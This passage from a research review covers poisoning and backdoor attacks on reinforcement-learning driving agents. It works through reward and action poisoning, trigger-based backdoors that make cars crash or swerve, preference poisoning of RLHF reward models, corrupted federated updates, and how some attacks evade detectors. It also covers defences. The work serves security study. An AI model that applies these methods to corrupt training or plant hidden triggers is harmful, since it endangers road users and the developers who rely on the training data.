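If τ = 0.01 and predictions have been perfect until step 25 of the monitoring period, the attacker can add an error of 0.5 in that step, since √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. A constant error could not exceed 0.1. Averaging over a long period therefore favours an attacker who waits for the critical moment. A shorter period or a lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

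### What could protect the training run?

An and colleagues suggest adversarial training, anomaly detection and learning methods that are less sensitive to bad data as defences, but they tested none of them. The most direct check is to compare each car's chosen action with the one it executed, and this also seems to be untested on jointly trained cars.

Such a check would flag any step where the two differ by more than a set tolerance, which has to allow for differences that developers introduce. If the training program multiplies commands by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, as Sisask and colleagues did, a chosen steering value of 0.5 can legitimately become anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The check would immediately flag the opposite action, −0.5. An attacker who stayed within the tolerance could have little more effect than the noise that developers add on purpose.

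A program that detects action poisoning by comparing chosen and executed actions has to take the chosen action directly from the policy's output. In An and colleagues' notation, the stored episode contains the replacement action, so comparing it with the executed action would show no difference. Even the policy's output would not reveal the exploration attack, which interferes before the policy selects an action. To catch that attack, the program could store the random numbers used for sampling and recalculate each choice afterwards. Neither check works if the attacker can also edit the records, so a separate component should keep them.

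Once the program has found a swap, it can correct the record or discard it. Algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, such as MADDPG, can use a corrected record because they can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. PPO relies on experience from its own recent policy, so discarding the record is safer. Either way, the neighbours' records still contain the effects of the swapped action.

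The same problem limits anomaly detection. An and colleagues propose excluding the data of any car whose behaviour differs strongly from its neighbours'. In the bottleneck, the poisoned car supplies about one record in 20. But at least five other cars are within 10 metres whenever it misbehaves, and they may be braking or crashing because of it. Excluding all six would discard 30% of the records from that moment. It could also exclude a car that brakes for an obstacle while the others accelerate, although the policy needs that car's data for training.

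*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving agents that train separately and send gradients (proposed changes to a shared network) to a roadside server. The server limits the influence of malicious agents, which alter the direction or size of their gradients before sending them. A victim of action poisoning is harder to detect this way because it calculates its gradient correctly from misleading experience, so the gradient may look normal.

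An attack that makes one car drive erratically during training is already close to adversarial training. Whether the other agents learn caution or bad habits from it probably depends on how often the car misbehaves and whether its records are used to train the shared network. Developers could keep the erratic car in traffic but leave its records out, which would let the other agents learn to cope with it. In Sharif and Marijan's results, retraining helped against one adversarial car and backfired against another, which suggests that developers would need to test each case.

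Feedback control might also limit the harm during training. If the attacker changes the action before it reaches the controller, the controller can bring the poisoned car back towards its planned path before the car blocks the road. If the attacker changes the controller's output instead, the controller would face the same problem as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where it coped with small errors but not large ones. An and colleagues' replacement actions can use the full range of steering and acceleration, so they would count as large errors.

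## How can false rewards teach bad driving, and what can a learner do about it?

An attacker who poisons rewards makes the training program score some of the driving wrongly, and the policy learns from those scores. Every car in the simulator still executes the action it chose, so nobody sees a car driving erratically.

### The smallest change that works

Suppose car A is the only learner at a merge, where going earns a reward of 8 and yielding earns 5. The attacker wants A to yield, and wants the reward for yielding to be higher by 1 so that small errors in A's estimates don't undo the attack. The attacker could raise the reward for yielding to 9 or lower the reward for going to 4, a change of 4 either way.

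Some papers instead measure the change as a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By this measure, the change is smaller when it is split between the two rewards. Raising one reward by 2 and lowering the other by 2 gives a distance of √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. A then learns from false rewards of 7 for yielding and 6 for going.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as

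minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, so that score(target policy) ≥ score(any other policy) + ι,

where R stands for the true rewards, R̂ for the false ones and ι for the margin. The score is the expected discounted reward, scaled so that earning 5 at every step gives a score of 5. With ten states and five actions in each, there are almost 10 million fixed policies, but the attacker doesn't have to compare the target with all of them. If every policy visits every state sooner or later, the target only has to beat the 40 policies that differ from it in a single state.

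### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the attacker works out the false rewards once and always reports the same one for the same situation and action. In an adaptive attack, the false reward also depends on what the agent has learned so far.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two against Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with the estimated value of each action in each state. After every step it updates one entry:

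new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose A's table gives going a value of 4 and yielding a value of 3, with α at 0.5. A happens to yield, and the true reward would leave the estimate at 3. An adaptive attacker who can read the table adds 2.2 to the reward, which raises the estimate by half of that, to 4.1. Yielding now looks better than going after a single false reward.

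An adaptive attacker can also use false rewards to lead the agent to the target states, where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. A fixed attacker has to wait for the agent to reach them by chance, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the total number of states. The upper bound on the adaptive attack's time grows much more slowly, but only if there are few target states. Each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate. With five actions and 10% exploration, that is a factor of 50 per target state, or 125,000 for three. The guarantee could therefore be useful to an attacker who wants to corrupt one decision at one junction, but hardly to one who wants to dictate the agent's policy for a whole drive.

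In a simulated corridor with five positions, the attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the far end. A fixed attack that could change each reward by up to 0.2 took effect slowly, and the agent was off target for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000. An adaptive attack cut this to about 30 steps, but it could change each reward by up to 1, so the two results are not directly comparable. In further tests, however, raising the limit barely helped fixed attacks, while adaptive attacks lost their advantage when the limit fell to 0.1.

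Zhang and colleagues also prove that very small changes cannot work. If the attacker can change each reward by at most c, the agent eventually learns the correct policy whenever

c < (1 − γ) × smallest gap / 2,

where the gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best in the same state. With γ at 0.9 and a gap of 2, the limit is 0.1. A second formula gives a level above which an attack is always possible, and for one decision with the same gap it is 1.9. The true boundary lies somewhere between. In the corridor, the two limits were 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks succeeded at 0.1.

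The researchers conclude that developers should design rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. A heavy crash penalty creates a large gap between safe and dangerous actions, but leaves the gap between two safe manoeuvres small. An attacker might therefore find it easier to teach a car to hold up traffic than to crash. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen all the gaps, but would not help against an attacker who could alter the rewards by ten times as much.

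The adaptive attacker in these experiments knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and reads the agent's table at every step. Other attacks require less knowledge. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment and explores before attacking. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2023), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made neural-network learners perform badly by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps. Their attacker also knows neither the algorithm nor the environment, but making an agent perform badly is easier than teaching it a chosen policy.

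In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker changes rewards and sometimes also replaces the recorded next state with another that could have followed the same action. For example, if A brakes and the car behind keeps its distance, the record might show that the car behind is closing in. Each record is plausible by itself, but a developer might notice that the state at the end of one record doesn't match the state at the start of the next, unless the attacker altered both.

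### Stored data and several cars

The dominant-strategy attack by Wu and colleagues makes the target action best for each agent whatever the others do. The attacker has the whole log and can calculate every change before training starts. The paper uses a small game to show why an attacker should consider the agents together. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's reward and the second is B's.

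| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A chooses 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both agents, A and B, to choose action 1. If B chooses action 1, A earns 3 from action 1 and 2 from action 2. If B chooses action 2, A earns 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Action 1 therefore earns A 1 more in both cases, and the same is true for B. If the attacker requires action 1 to be better by a margin of 1 or less, it does not need to change any rewards.

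An attacker who treats A as a lone learner ignores B's choices and sees only that action 1 has earned 3 or 1 and action 2 has earned 2 or 0. Which action looks better depends on how often each combination appears in the log. Suppose both agents chose 1 in 10 records, both chose 2 in another 10, and each mixed combination appeared in 90. Action 1 then earned A an average of (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.2, and action 2 earned (90 × 2 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 1.8. To make action 1 beat action 2 by 1, the attacker would have to raise action 1's average by 1.6 across 100 records, a total change of 160. B's figures are the same, so attacking the agents separately requires a total change of 320, while attacking them jointly requires no change.

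This saving requires each agent to see the other's actions in the log, but only its own rewards. Centralised training normally provides that information. Cars that learned only from their own actions would average over their neighbours' choices, as in the second calculation.

In episodes with several steps, an action's value also depends on later rewards, so Wu and colleagues start at the last step and work backwards. They show that an attacker can find the smallest total change to the rewards by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

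Cautious learners make the attack harder. If each average reward is uncertain by ρ, rewards must stay between −b and b, and an episode has H steps, a solution exists whenever

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1) × ρ

for every combination of state and joint action. The uncertainty shrinks as the log grows, so a larger log makes it easier to guarantee success. The amount of data can be enormous. Take two cars with five actions each, 1,000 possible road states, 20 steps, rewards from −10 to 10, a margin of 1 and a 5% chance of error. By the paper's formula, every joint action has to appear about 7,900 times in every state at every step, which adds up to almost 4 billion records. An attack may well work with fewer, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

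For some logs the cost is zero, as in the game. In the worst case, where every reward favours the opposite of what the attacker wants, it is at least

N × H × S × n × Aⁿ⁻¹ × (2b + 2ρ + ι),

where N is the number of times each combination appears, S the number of states, n the number of cars and A the number of actions per car. With five actions, moving from two cars to six makes this 1,875 times as large. That sounds like strong protection for large groups, but the log grows almost as quickly. If each combination appears equally often, the average change per stored reward is the same for six cars as for two. The paper describes the exponential growth as the price of assuming so little about the learners. An attacker content with a weaker kind of equilibrium might pay less.

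The paper is purely theoretical and mentions autonomous driving only as a possible target. In 2022, the researchers knew of no defence for groups of agents that learn from a poisoned log.

### Why some environments resist

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact test of whether an attacker can teach a given target policy with little tampering. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of features φ describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, φ · θ, and the probability of each next state is also a weighted sum of them, with different weights.

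The attacker looks for false weights θ̂ that make the gap g as large as possible under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least g more than any other action.
- The rewards for target actions stay as they were.
- The weights stay within their normal size limit.

If the largest possible g is positive, the attack requires little tampering, because the attacker changes rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. If g is zero or negative, the attacker must keep changing rewards at a steady rate for as long as training lasts against at least one standard learning algorithm. The paper calls such environments intrinsically robust because that algorithm has no special protection.

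Modelling reward with only a few features can make a learner harder to attack, because it limits the behaviours that false rewards can teach. Suppose a car chooses between 40, 50 and 60 km/h, and its reward has the form a + b × speed. An attacker who wants it to drive at 50 needs b to be positive, so that 50 beats 40, and negative, so that 50 beats 60. No false rewards can achieve this, because the learner fits a straight line to them, and a straight line has no peak in the middle. The attacker could easily teach the car to drive at 60, since that only requires b to be positive.

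Where actions lead can also make a learner resistant to false rewards. In Liu and Lai's two-step game, the target action usually leads to a poor state, and the largest possible g is −0.44 if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can avoid this limit by also changing where the car goes.

Having few features can protect a learner from false rewards, but it can also keep the learner from finding the best behaviour. A learner that can only fit straight lines could not learn to drive at 50 even if 50 really were the best speed. The neural networks in driving agents can represent peaks almost anywhere, so they probably rarely have this protection. The consequences of actions may protect learners in traffic more often, since braking still slows the car even when it earns a false reward.

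The researchers tested their prediction on three standard control tasks: a two-legged running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned linear features for each one. Attacks predicted to work achieved the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of cases. Attacks predicted to fail did so in 88% to 93% of cases, so roughly one in ten still succeeded.

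The features differed between training runs, and the same task could come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, so the result depends partly on how the learner represents the task. The paper concludes that the test accurately predicts attacks on the original environments, but it warns earlier that the guarantee may not carry over to them. The test also covers one target policy at a time, so a car that resists learning to drive at 50 may have no protection against learning to drive at 60.

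### Working back to the true rewards

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change leaves a clue. In the first example, A observes rewards of 7 for yielding and 6 for going, which differ by exactly the margin of 1 that the attacker wanted. Banihashem and colleagues built a defence on this clue. If A knows how the attacker works, it can list the true rewards that could have produced the false ones. The attacker must have raised the reward for yielding and lowered the reward for going by the same amount x, which may be zero, so the true rewards were 7 − x for yielding and 6 + x for going.

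If A goes with probability p, its true average reward is

(1 − p)(7 − x) + p(6 + x) = 7 − p + (2p − 1)x.

When p is below ½, a large x can make this value arbitrarily low. When p is ½ or more, the worst case is x = 0, which gives 7 − p. The best choice is therefore p = ½, which earns A 6.5 whatever the value of x. The true rewards were 5 and 8, so the defence recovers half of the reward lost to the attack.

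The same method works for longer problems with finitely many states. The defender considers all the true rewards that the attacker could have turned into the observed ones, and chooses the policy whose worst score across them is highest. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the false rewards. A developer can calculate the score under the false rewards from the poisoned data, and so has a guaranteed minimum for the true score without knowing the true rewards. A policy chosen only to maximise the false rewards has no such minimum.

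In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34. The defence also improved the score in two other small environments, as long as the defender's guess about the margin was high enough.

That guess is a weak point. If the defender assumes that the margin is at most 0.5 when it is really 1, the observed rewards look untouched, and the defence adopts the attacker's policy. A guess that is too high lowers A's reward when there has been no attack. If 7 and 6 were the true rewards, going half the time would earn A 0.5 less per merge on average. An attacker who knows the defender's guess can choose a larger margin, but must then change the rewards more.

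The proofs also require the attacker to make the smallest possible change to the rewards, measured by straight-line distance. An attacker who raised only the reward for yielding, or added a little extra noise, would leave a different pattern. Random noise added after the attack lowered the defence's score because the defence could no longer find all the actions the attacker had placed exactly at the margin. A wider tolerance helped against the noise but could lower the score without it. The guaranteed minimum always holds under these assumptions, but in some environments the defence can have a lower true score than the attacker's policy.

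The method covers only one agent. In the earlier two-car merge, the attacker wants both cars to yield. If each car applied the defence separately, expecting the other to yield, and the attacker split the changes as before, each would go half the time and they would crash in a quarter of merges. Their average true reward would be (10 + 8 + 2 − 20) / 4 = 0, less than the 2 they would get by obeying the attacker. Cooperative driving agents would need to work out a joint defence.

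### Defences that learn about the attacker

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) addresses the problem of guessing the margin. In each round of its model, the attacker chooses a margin and poisons a new set of rewards, and the defender guesses the margin and computes a policy. The defender then learns the policy's true score and uses it to adjust the next guess. The attacker sees the defender's guess and policy and learns from them too.

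Leaving out a constant, the defender's total shortfall compared with the best single guess is at most

√(T × D × ln D),

where T is the number of rounds and D the number of possible guesses. With ten guesses and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 480, or 0.05 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, no method can make the shortfall grow more slowly with T, even if the defender sees the true rewards afterwards. If they vary randomly around a steady average, a second method does better, especially against an attacker who changes strategy slowly. Nika and colleagues also show that defences which ignore the false rewards or the way the attacker works can keep falling short at a constant rate.

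The true score required at the end of each round is hard to get, because a victim of reward poisoning lacks a reliable measure of driving quality. A developer might get such a measure by testing each new policy in a second simulator that the attacker can't reach. But 10,000 rounds would mean training and testing 10,000 policies, and a developer with that test could also use it to reject bad policies directly.

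Other defences do not require a model of how the attacker calculates its changes. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, train an attacker and a learner together. The attacker falsifies rewards to lower the learner's true reward, and the learner practises finding good actions from the false data. The learner is a transformer that adapts to each new task from the history it has just observed, without changing its network weights. As with the observation attacks, such training probably works better if the real attacker resembles the one in training. Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent in several environments to reduce the influence of false rewards. This would help less if all the environments used the same corrupted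 scoring code.

### How could an attacker reach a driving reward?

Most driving rewards come from a formula in the simulator, so an attacker would have to alter the simulator or the program that connects it to the learner to change them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an untrusted simulator as a practical example. Recalculating the rewards would expose most direct changes, but an attacker who controls the simulator can also falsify the positions and speeds that go into the formula.

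An attacker could also falsify the rewards assigned to recorded drives. If a company automatically scores its logs for harsh braking, short gaps and delays, the attacker could corrupt the scoring program or the measurements it uses. Recalculating the scores would catch a corrupted program but not corrupted measurements. In federated learning, where vehicles train separately and combine their updates, false rewards used by one participant could also affect the shared policy.

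Human ratings are harder to check because no formula gives the right answer. In a common method, people compare two recordings and say which is better, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Suppose 80 out of 100 comparisons favour a smooth merge over an abrupt one. An attacker who reversed 35 of the 80 would leave only 45 in favour, and the reward model would learn to score abrupt merges higher. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on this kind of comparison data, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on reward models called RankPoison. An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues recall that Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay just by interacting with it. Passengers could perhaps do something similar to a fleet that learned from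 their ratings.

No published experiment seems to have tested reward poisoning on jointly trained cars. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of driving security, describes reward attacks, including one on drones, but none on cooperative vehicles.

In the nearest case, Choi, Cho and Lee (2025) describe corrupting a fraction of the rewards of a cooperative ride-sharing dispatcher, in a short conference report titled *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They report that the dispatcher learned to favour unprofitable areas, that small attacks were indistinguishable from ordinary training noise, and that larger teams were easier to attack. Their project page gives no figures for these results.

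A second project page for *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a different experiment, in which ten simulated four-legged robots learn to walk. When any robot touches a cube the attacker has placed, all ten receive a reward of 100, compared with at most 1 per step for walking well. According to the page, the robots abandon walking for the cube, but its results table is empty and its graphs are placeholders. Together, the two pages are very weak evidence.

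The claim that larger teams are easier to attack is plausible for some reward schemes and doubtful for others. If each agent in a team of ten receives a false reward of 100 in full, the team receives 1,000 in total. If the team instead averages its members' rewards and only one of them is false, each agent receives an extra 10, which totals 100. CoPO's neighbourhood reward is an average of this kind, so in dense traffic a single false reward would reach more cars but change each car's reward less.

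## How does corrupted training data plant hidden behaviour, and can it be found?

Ordinary reward poisoning affects all of a car's driving, so test drives can reveal it. A car with a backdoor drives normally until it meets the trigger, which may be a pattern in an image, a combination of speeds or a sequence of movements by another car.

### How a policy learns a backdoor

Suppose car A learns from a log of moments when the gap ahead is closing. Braking earned a reward of 1 each time, and accelerating, which appears in 100 records, earned −10 each time. The attacker adds 50 records containing the trigger, a van that drifts sideways twice within its lane. Each lists the action as "accelerate", whatever the car really did, and the reward as 10.

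If A's network ignored the van, accelerating would appear to earn (100 × −10 + 50 × 10) / 150, or about −3.3, and A would always brake. But accelerating earns 10 with a drifting van and −10 without one, so the network predicts rewards much more accurately if it takes the van into account. Normal training therefore teaches it to distinguish the two cases, and A still brakes in every drive without a drifting van.

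With π for a clean policy, π_b for the backdoored one, x for an observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger added, the attacker wants

π_b(x) ≈ π(x) and π_b(f(x)) ≈ target behaviour.

Experiments usually report one number for each condition: how well the policy performs without the trigger, and how often the attack succeeds with it.

### From image patches to a following distance

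TrojDRL, from 2019, was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, according to *BehaviorGuard*. Its trigger is a small patch of pixels in the corner of an Atari game's screen. During training, the attacker gives the agent a high reward for taking a chosen action, or a random one, while the patch is visible. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests on Breakout, a patch of three by three pixels cut the average score from 445 to 33 when the attack targeted a chosen action, and to 212 when it targeted random actions.

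A patch works well in a game because the attacker can write directly to the screen. On a road, it would have to be a printed object, and its appearance would change with distance, angle and light.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, avoided this problem by using speeds and distances as the trigger. They used SUMO to simulate 21 vehicles on a 230-metre circular track, where one automated car had learned to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The attacker retrains the finished controller on a mixture of about 80,000 genuine and 800 trigger samples, then passes it to the user.

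In the crash attack, the trigger is a state in which the automated car drives at about 4.0 metres per second, 2.4 metres behind a car moving at 2.0 metres per second. The backdoored controller accelerates in this state, where a clean one would brake. The attacker drives the car ahead and only has to slow down at the right moment. The motive could be an insurance claim, because many countries hold the driver behind responsible.

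In one run, the automated car was 2.17 metres from the attacker's car and closing at 1.76 metres per second. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared, and the car hit the attacker's car a second later. The clean controller braked in time. The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one.

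A second backdoor made the car brake sharply and then accelerate, which brought back the waves it had learned to remove. The crash attack also worked on a two-lane track.

Wang and colleagues chose trigger values well within the normal range of traffic data, and neither of the two detectors they tried on the training samples could tell the trigger samples from genuine ones. The first detector looks for samples whose internal features are unusually far from the average. The second sorts the network's internal activity into two groups and scores how clearly they separate, with higher scores meaning clearer separation. The score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data.

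A trigger that resembles normal traffic can also occur by accident. This was unlikely in the simulation, because the smoothed traffic settled at gaps of about 5 metres. In a city queue, a car might often come within 2.4 metres of a slower one, and the backdoor could then cause crashes the attacker never planned.

### Poisoned driving logs

BAFFLE, a 2024 attack, plants backdoors in open datasets for reinforcement learning. Any agent trained on such a dataset learns the backdoor.

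The multi-vehicle attack by Chen and colleagues applies this to driving logs in MetaDrive. They assume the attacker is an outside company that labels the data and can rewrite the recorded actions and rewards, but knows nothing about the training algorithm. In one version, the trigger is two cars passing the victim at the same time, one on each side, which makes the victim suddenly turn left.

To produce such triggers, the researchers wrote the required movements as logical conditions, such as "car 1 must enter this area between these two times". They gave the attacking cars simple driving rules, scored the resulting paths against the conditions, and varied starting positions and speeds until the score was positive.

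In a first attempt, the poisoned car also swerved when only one car passed, because this looks similar to the trigger, and that gave the attack away. The researchers therefore added records to the log of the car driving correctly in situations similar to the trigger. These records reduced the car's failure rate in such situations from 78–100% of drives to at most 13%.

With a tenth of the training data poisoned, the agent trained with the best of the tested algorithms failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of drives with the trigger, depending on the trigger and the map. Simple triggers worked better than those that needed careful coordination. On the hardest maps, the agent poisoned with the two-car trigger also failed in 33% of drives where the trigger was absent, compared with 18% for a clean agent, so a thorough comparison of the two might have raised suspicion.

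Smoothing the recorded paths during training cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the car brake, but had no effect when it made the car turn left. A second training defence, which limits how much any one record can change the network and adds random noise, did not prevent any failures, probably because the poisoned records do not produce unusually large changes.

Learning methods that tolerate a small share of corrupted records may not help much either. In the drifting van example, the attacker's records could make up 5% of the log and still include every record in which a van drifts twice. A method that discards extreme rewards in each situation would then have no uncorrupted records of that situation to learn from.

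### Backdoors in cooperative teams

MARNet, the 2022 attack with separate modules for trigger, actions and reward, puts a backdoor into every member of a team. According to *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the trigger can be something that never occurs in normal operation or something that could. A separately trained expert model guides the poisoned agents' choice of actions, and a changed team reward encourages their worst actions. In the tests for *BehaviorGuard*, the trigger cut the win rate from 99% to 22% for a team trained with QMIX, a common cooperative algorithm, and from 95% to 36% for one trained with another algorithm, COMA.

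One4All, from 2023, needs to poison only one agent. Its two attacks, SNPA and TAPA, manipulate that agent's observations or its reward function. The trigger is a certain distance between agents. When it occurs, the poisoned agent takes an action chosen by the attacker that makes the team fail.

If cars share one network, a backdoor in it is present in every car, and a trigger that several cars can observe would affect all of them at once. An attack through a single agent is more like compromising one manufacturer's cars in a mixed fleet.

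### BLAST: a backdoor that spreads harm

Fang and colleagues designed BLAST to make a whole team fail through one agent. The attacker takes a trained team and retrains only one member.

The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an outsider, such as an enemy unit in StarCraft. The outsider must be in a certain position relative to the poisoned agent at each of four or five consecutive steps. No single observation contains the whole trigger, so the agent can recognise it only because its network has a memory, which cooperative agents commonly use to compensate for their limited view. The harmful behaviour begins once the sequence is complete and lasts for a set number of steps, 20 or 40 in the experiments.

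During those steps, the poisoned agent learns from a false reward,

(1 − λ) × closeness to failure + λ × number of teammates led astray.

The first term rises as the teammates' next observations get closer to a known failure. The attacker finds that failure by recording many games and picking the moment with the lowest team reward. For the second term, the training program runs the same step with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator, runs it again with the malicious action, and counts the teammates whose next actions differ. If B yields after the normal action but goes after the malicious one, and C yields after both, the count is 1.

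The attack works best with both terms. With eight StarCraft agents, it cut the win rate by 84% with the first term alone, 16% with the second alone, and 97% with both weighted equally. The table shows win rates in percent for two of the three algorithms tested. VDN, which sums the agents' individual value estimates to get a team value, gave similar results to QMIX.

| Team | Algorithm | Before retraining | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
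|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 agents | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 |
| 5 agents | VDN | 95.1 | 93.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 agents | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| 8 agents | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 agents | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |

MAPPO was somewhat more resistant, and its backdoor was easier to notice because its win rate without the trigger fell by up to seven points. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack* (2024), an earlier version that reversed the agent's normal reward, reported a success rate of 91.6%.

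In recorded games, the poisoned agent left the main fight but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some followed it into bad positions, and the others no longer concentrated their fire. In a second environment, where eight agents hunt ten targets, most of the team took a while to recover after the attack period ended.

A driver might find the trigger hard to perform. In one version, the relative position has to fall within a window 0.02 wide at each of five steps. If 1.00 stood for 50 metres and there were ten steps per second, the driver would have to hit five one-metre windows within half a second. In the experiments, a program took control of an enemy unit that was already in the right starting position. A wider window would make the trigger easier to perform but also more likely to occur by accident.

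### Triggers performed by another agent

The idea of triggering a backdoor through behaviour comes from competitive games. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent's actions activate the backdoor, and the victim's win rate falls by 17% to 37%. A trigger may go unseen when agents cannot always observe each other, as also happens in traffic. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem by training a separate trigger policy that teaches one agent to influence the others' observations efficiently.

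*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a supply-chain attack, in which a developer downloads pre-trained agents to use as partners or opponents in training. These agents take only permitted actions, but they respond to the victim in ways that reward it for behaving badly after a trigger. The paper reports results that match those of earlier attacks, although the attacker never alters an observation or reward in the developer's system. In driving, the downloaded agents would be background drivers. Checking the log for false entries would not reveal the attack, as with implicit poisoning.

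### Corrupted updates in a shared fleet

In federated learning, the simplest rule is to average the gradients that the vehicles send to the server. If four honest vehicles propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for one weight of the network and an attacker proposes −6, the average is −0.34 and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The attacker barely changes the median, which is 1.0 instead of 1.05.

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* tested averaging and three more robust rules on simulated highway driving, using drone recordings of traffic on Interstate 695 in Baltimore. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the single gradient closest to its neighbours. The attacks are meant to make the shared policy fail in general, not to plant a backdoor. The table gives the percentage of test runs without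 a collision.

| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FTI | 12.5 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| MinSum | 10.3 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive | 14.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 13.7 |

In all but one case, the robust rules did about as badly as simple averaging. The attacker was very strong because it knew the aggregation rule and every vehicle's gradient. According to the paper, honest gradients also differ much more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary federated learning. For example, if five honest vehicles propose −1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4, two attackers can both propose −1 without standing out. The median falls from 1.5 to 1, and the attackers can repeat this every round.

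The paper's own method, SecApp, filters twice. It first keeps gradients that lie within a distance ψ of more than half of all gradients, and picks the one closest to their average as the centre. It then averages all gradients that satisfy

distance from last round's result ≤ λ × the centre's distance from last round's result.

In the first example, with ψ = 0.5, the four honest gradients pass and the centre is 1.1. If last round's result was 0.8 and λ = 2, the server accepts any gradient within 0.6 of 0.8. This range includes all four honest gradients but excludes −6, so the result is 1.075.

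The published algorithm applies the second filter to every vehicle's gradient, including those that failed the first. An attacker's proposal of 0.25 would fail the first filter because it is too far from the others, but it would pass the second and lower the result to 0.91. Applying the second filter only to gradients that passed the first would prevent this.

If fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious, SecApp's training is proven to approach a point where small changes no longer improve the policy. The remaining error shrinks with more driving data per round, but not with more rounds. According to its paper, SecApp did better than existing defences under thirteen attacks. However, the guarantee concerns average reward, and a policy with a well-made backdoor also earns a high average reward when the trigger is absent.

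Attackers can also split a backdoor among themselves. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee*, several participants each share a policy that contains only one component of the backdoor. An honest agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor. Examining each policy separately would reveal at most one component.

### Reconstructing the trigger

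Several defences look for the trigger in a finished policy and then retrain the policy to ignore it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for competitive agents, where an opponent's actions are the trigger. It trains an opponent to minimise the suspect agent's total reward. If the opponent finds actions that make this reward collapse abnormally, those actions are probably the trigger, and further training makes the agent unlearn its response to them.

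BIRD, also from 2023, searches for a change to the observations that acts as a trigger and raises an alarm if the reward then drops abnormally. SHINE, from 2024, collects runs in which the policy misbehaves and identifies the features that led to the bad actions. Both then retrain the policy.

Fang and colleagues tested the detector BIRD on nine policies containing the BLAST backdoor, and it detected only two. BIRD checks for a drop in reward while the suspected trigger is present, but BLAST causes harm after the trigger has gone. A longer observation period might help, but the reward would then also vary for many reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

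The search is even harder when the trigger consists of several cars' movements. A program looking for a patch has to find a few pixels, but to find the trigger in the attack on driving logs, it would have to find the right paths for two cars over several seconds. Near-misses would not help narrow the search, because the attacker trained the policy to ignore them.

### BehaviorGuard: watching the actions instead

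BehaviorGuard does not look for the trigger. It compares a policy's action probabilities with those recorded in clean runs and calculates a drift score at every step:

drift = ½ × Σ ((p − μ) / σ)².

The sum runs over the possible actions. For each action, p is its current probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its probability in the clean runs.

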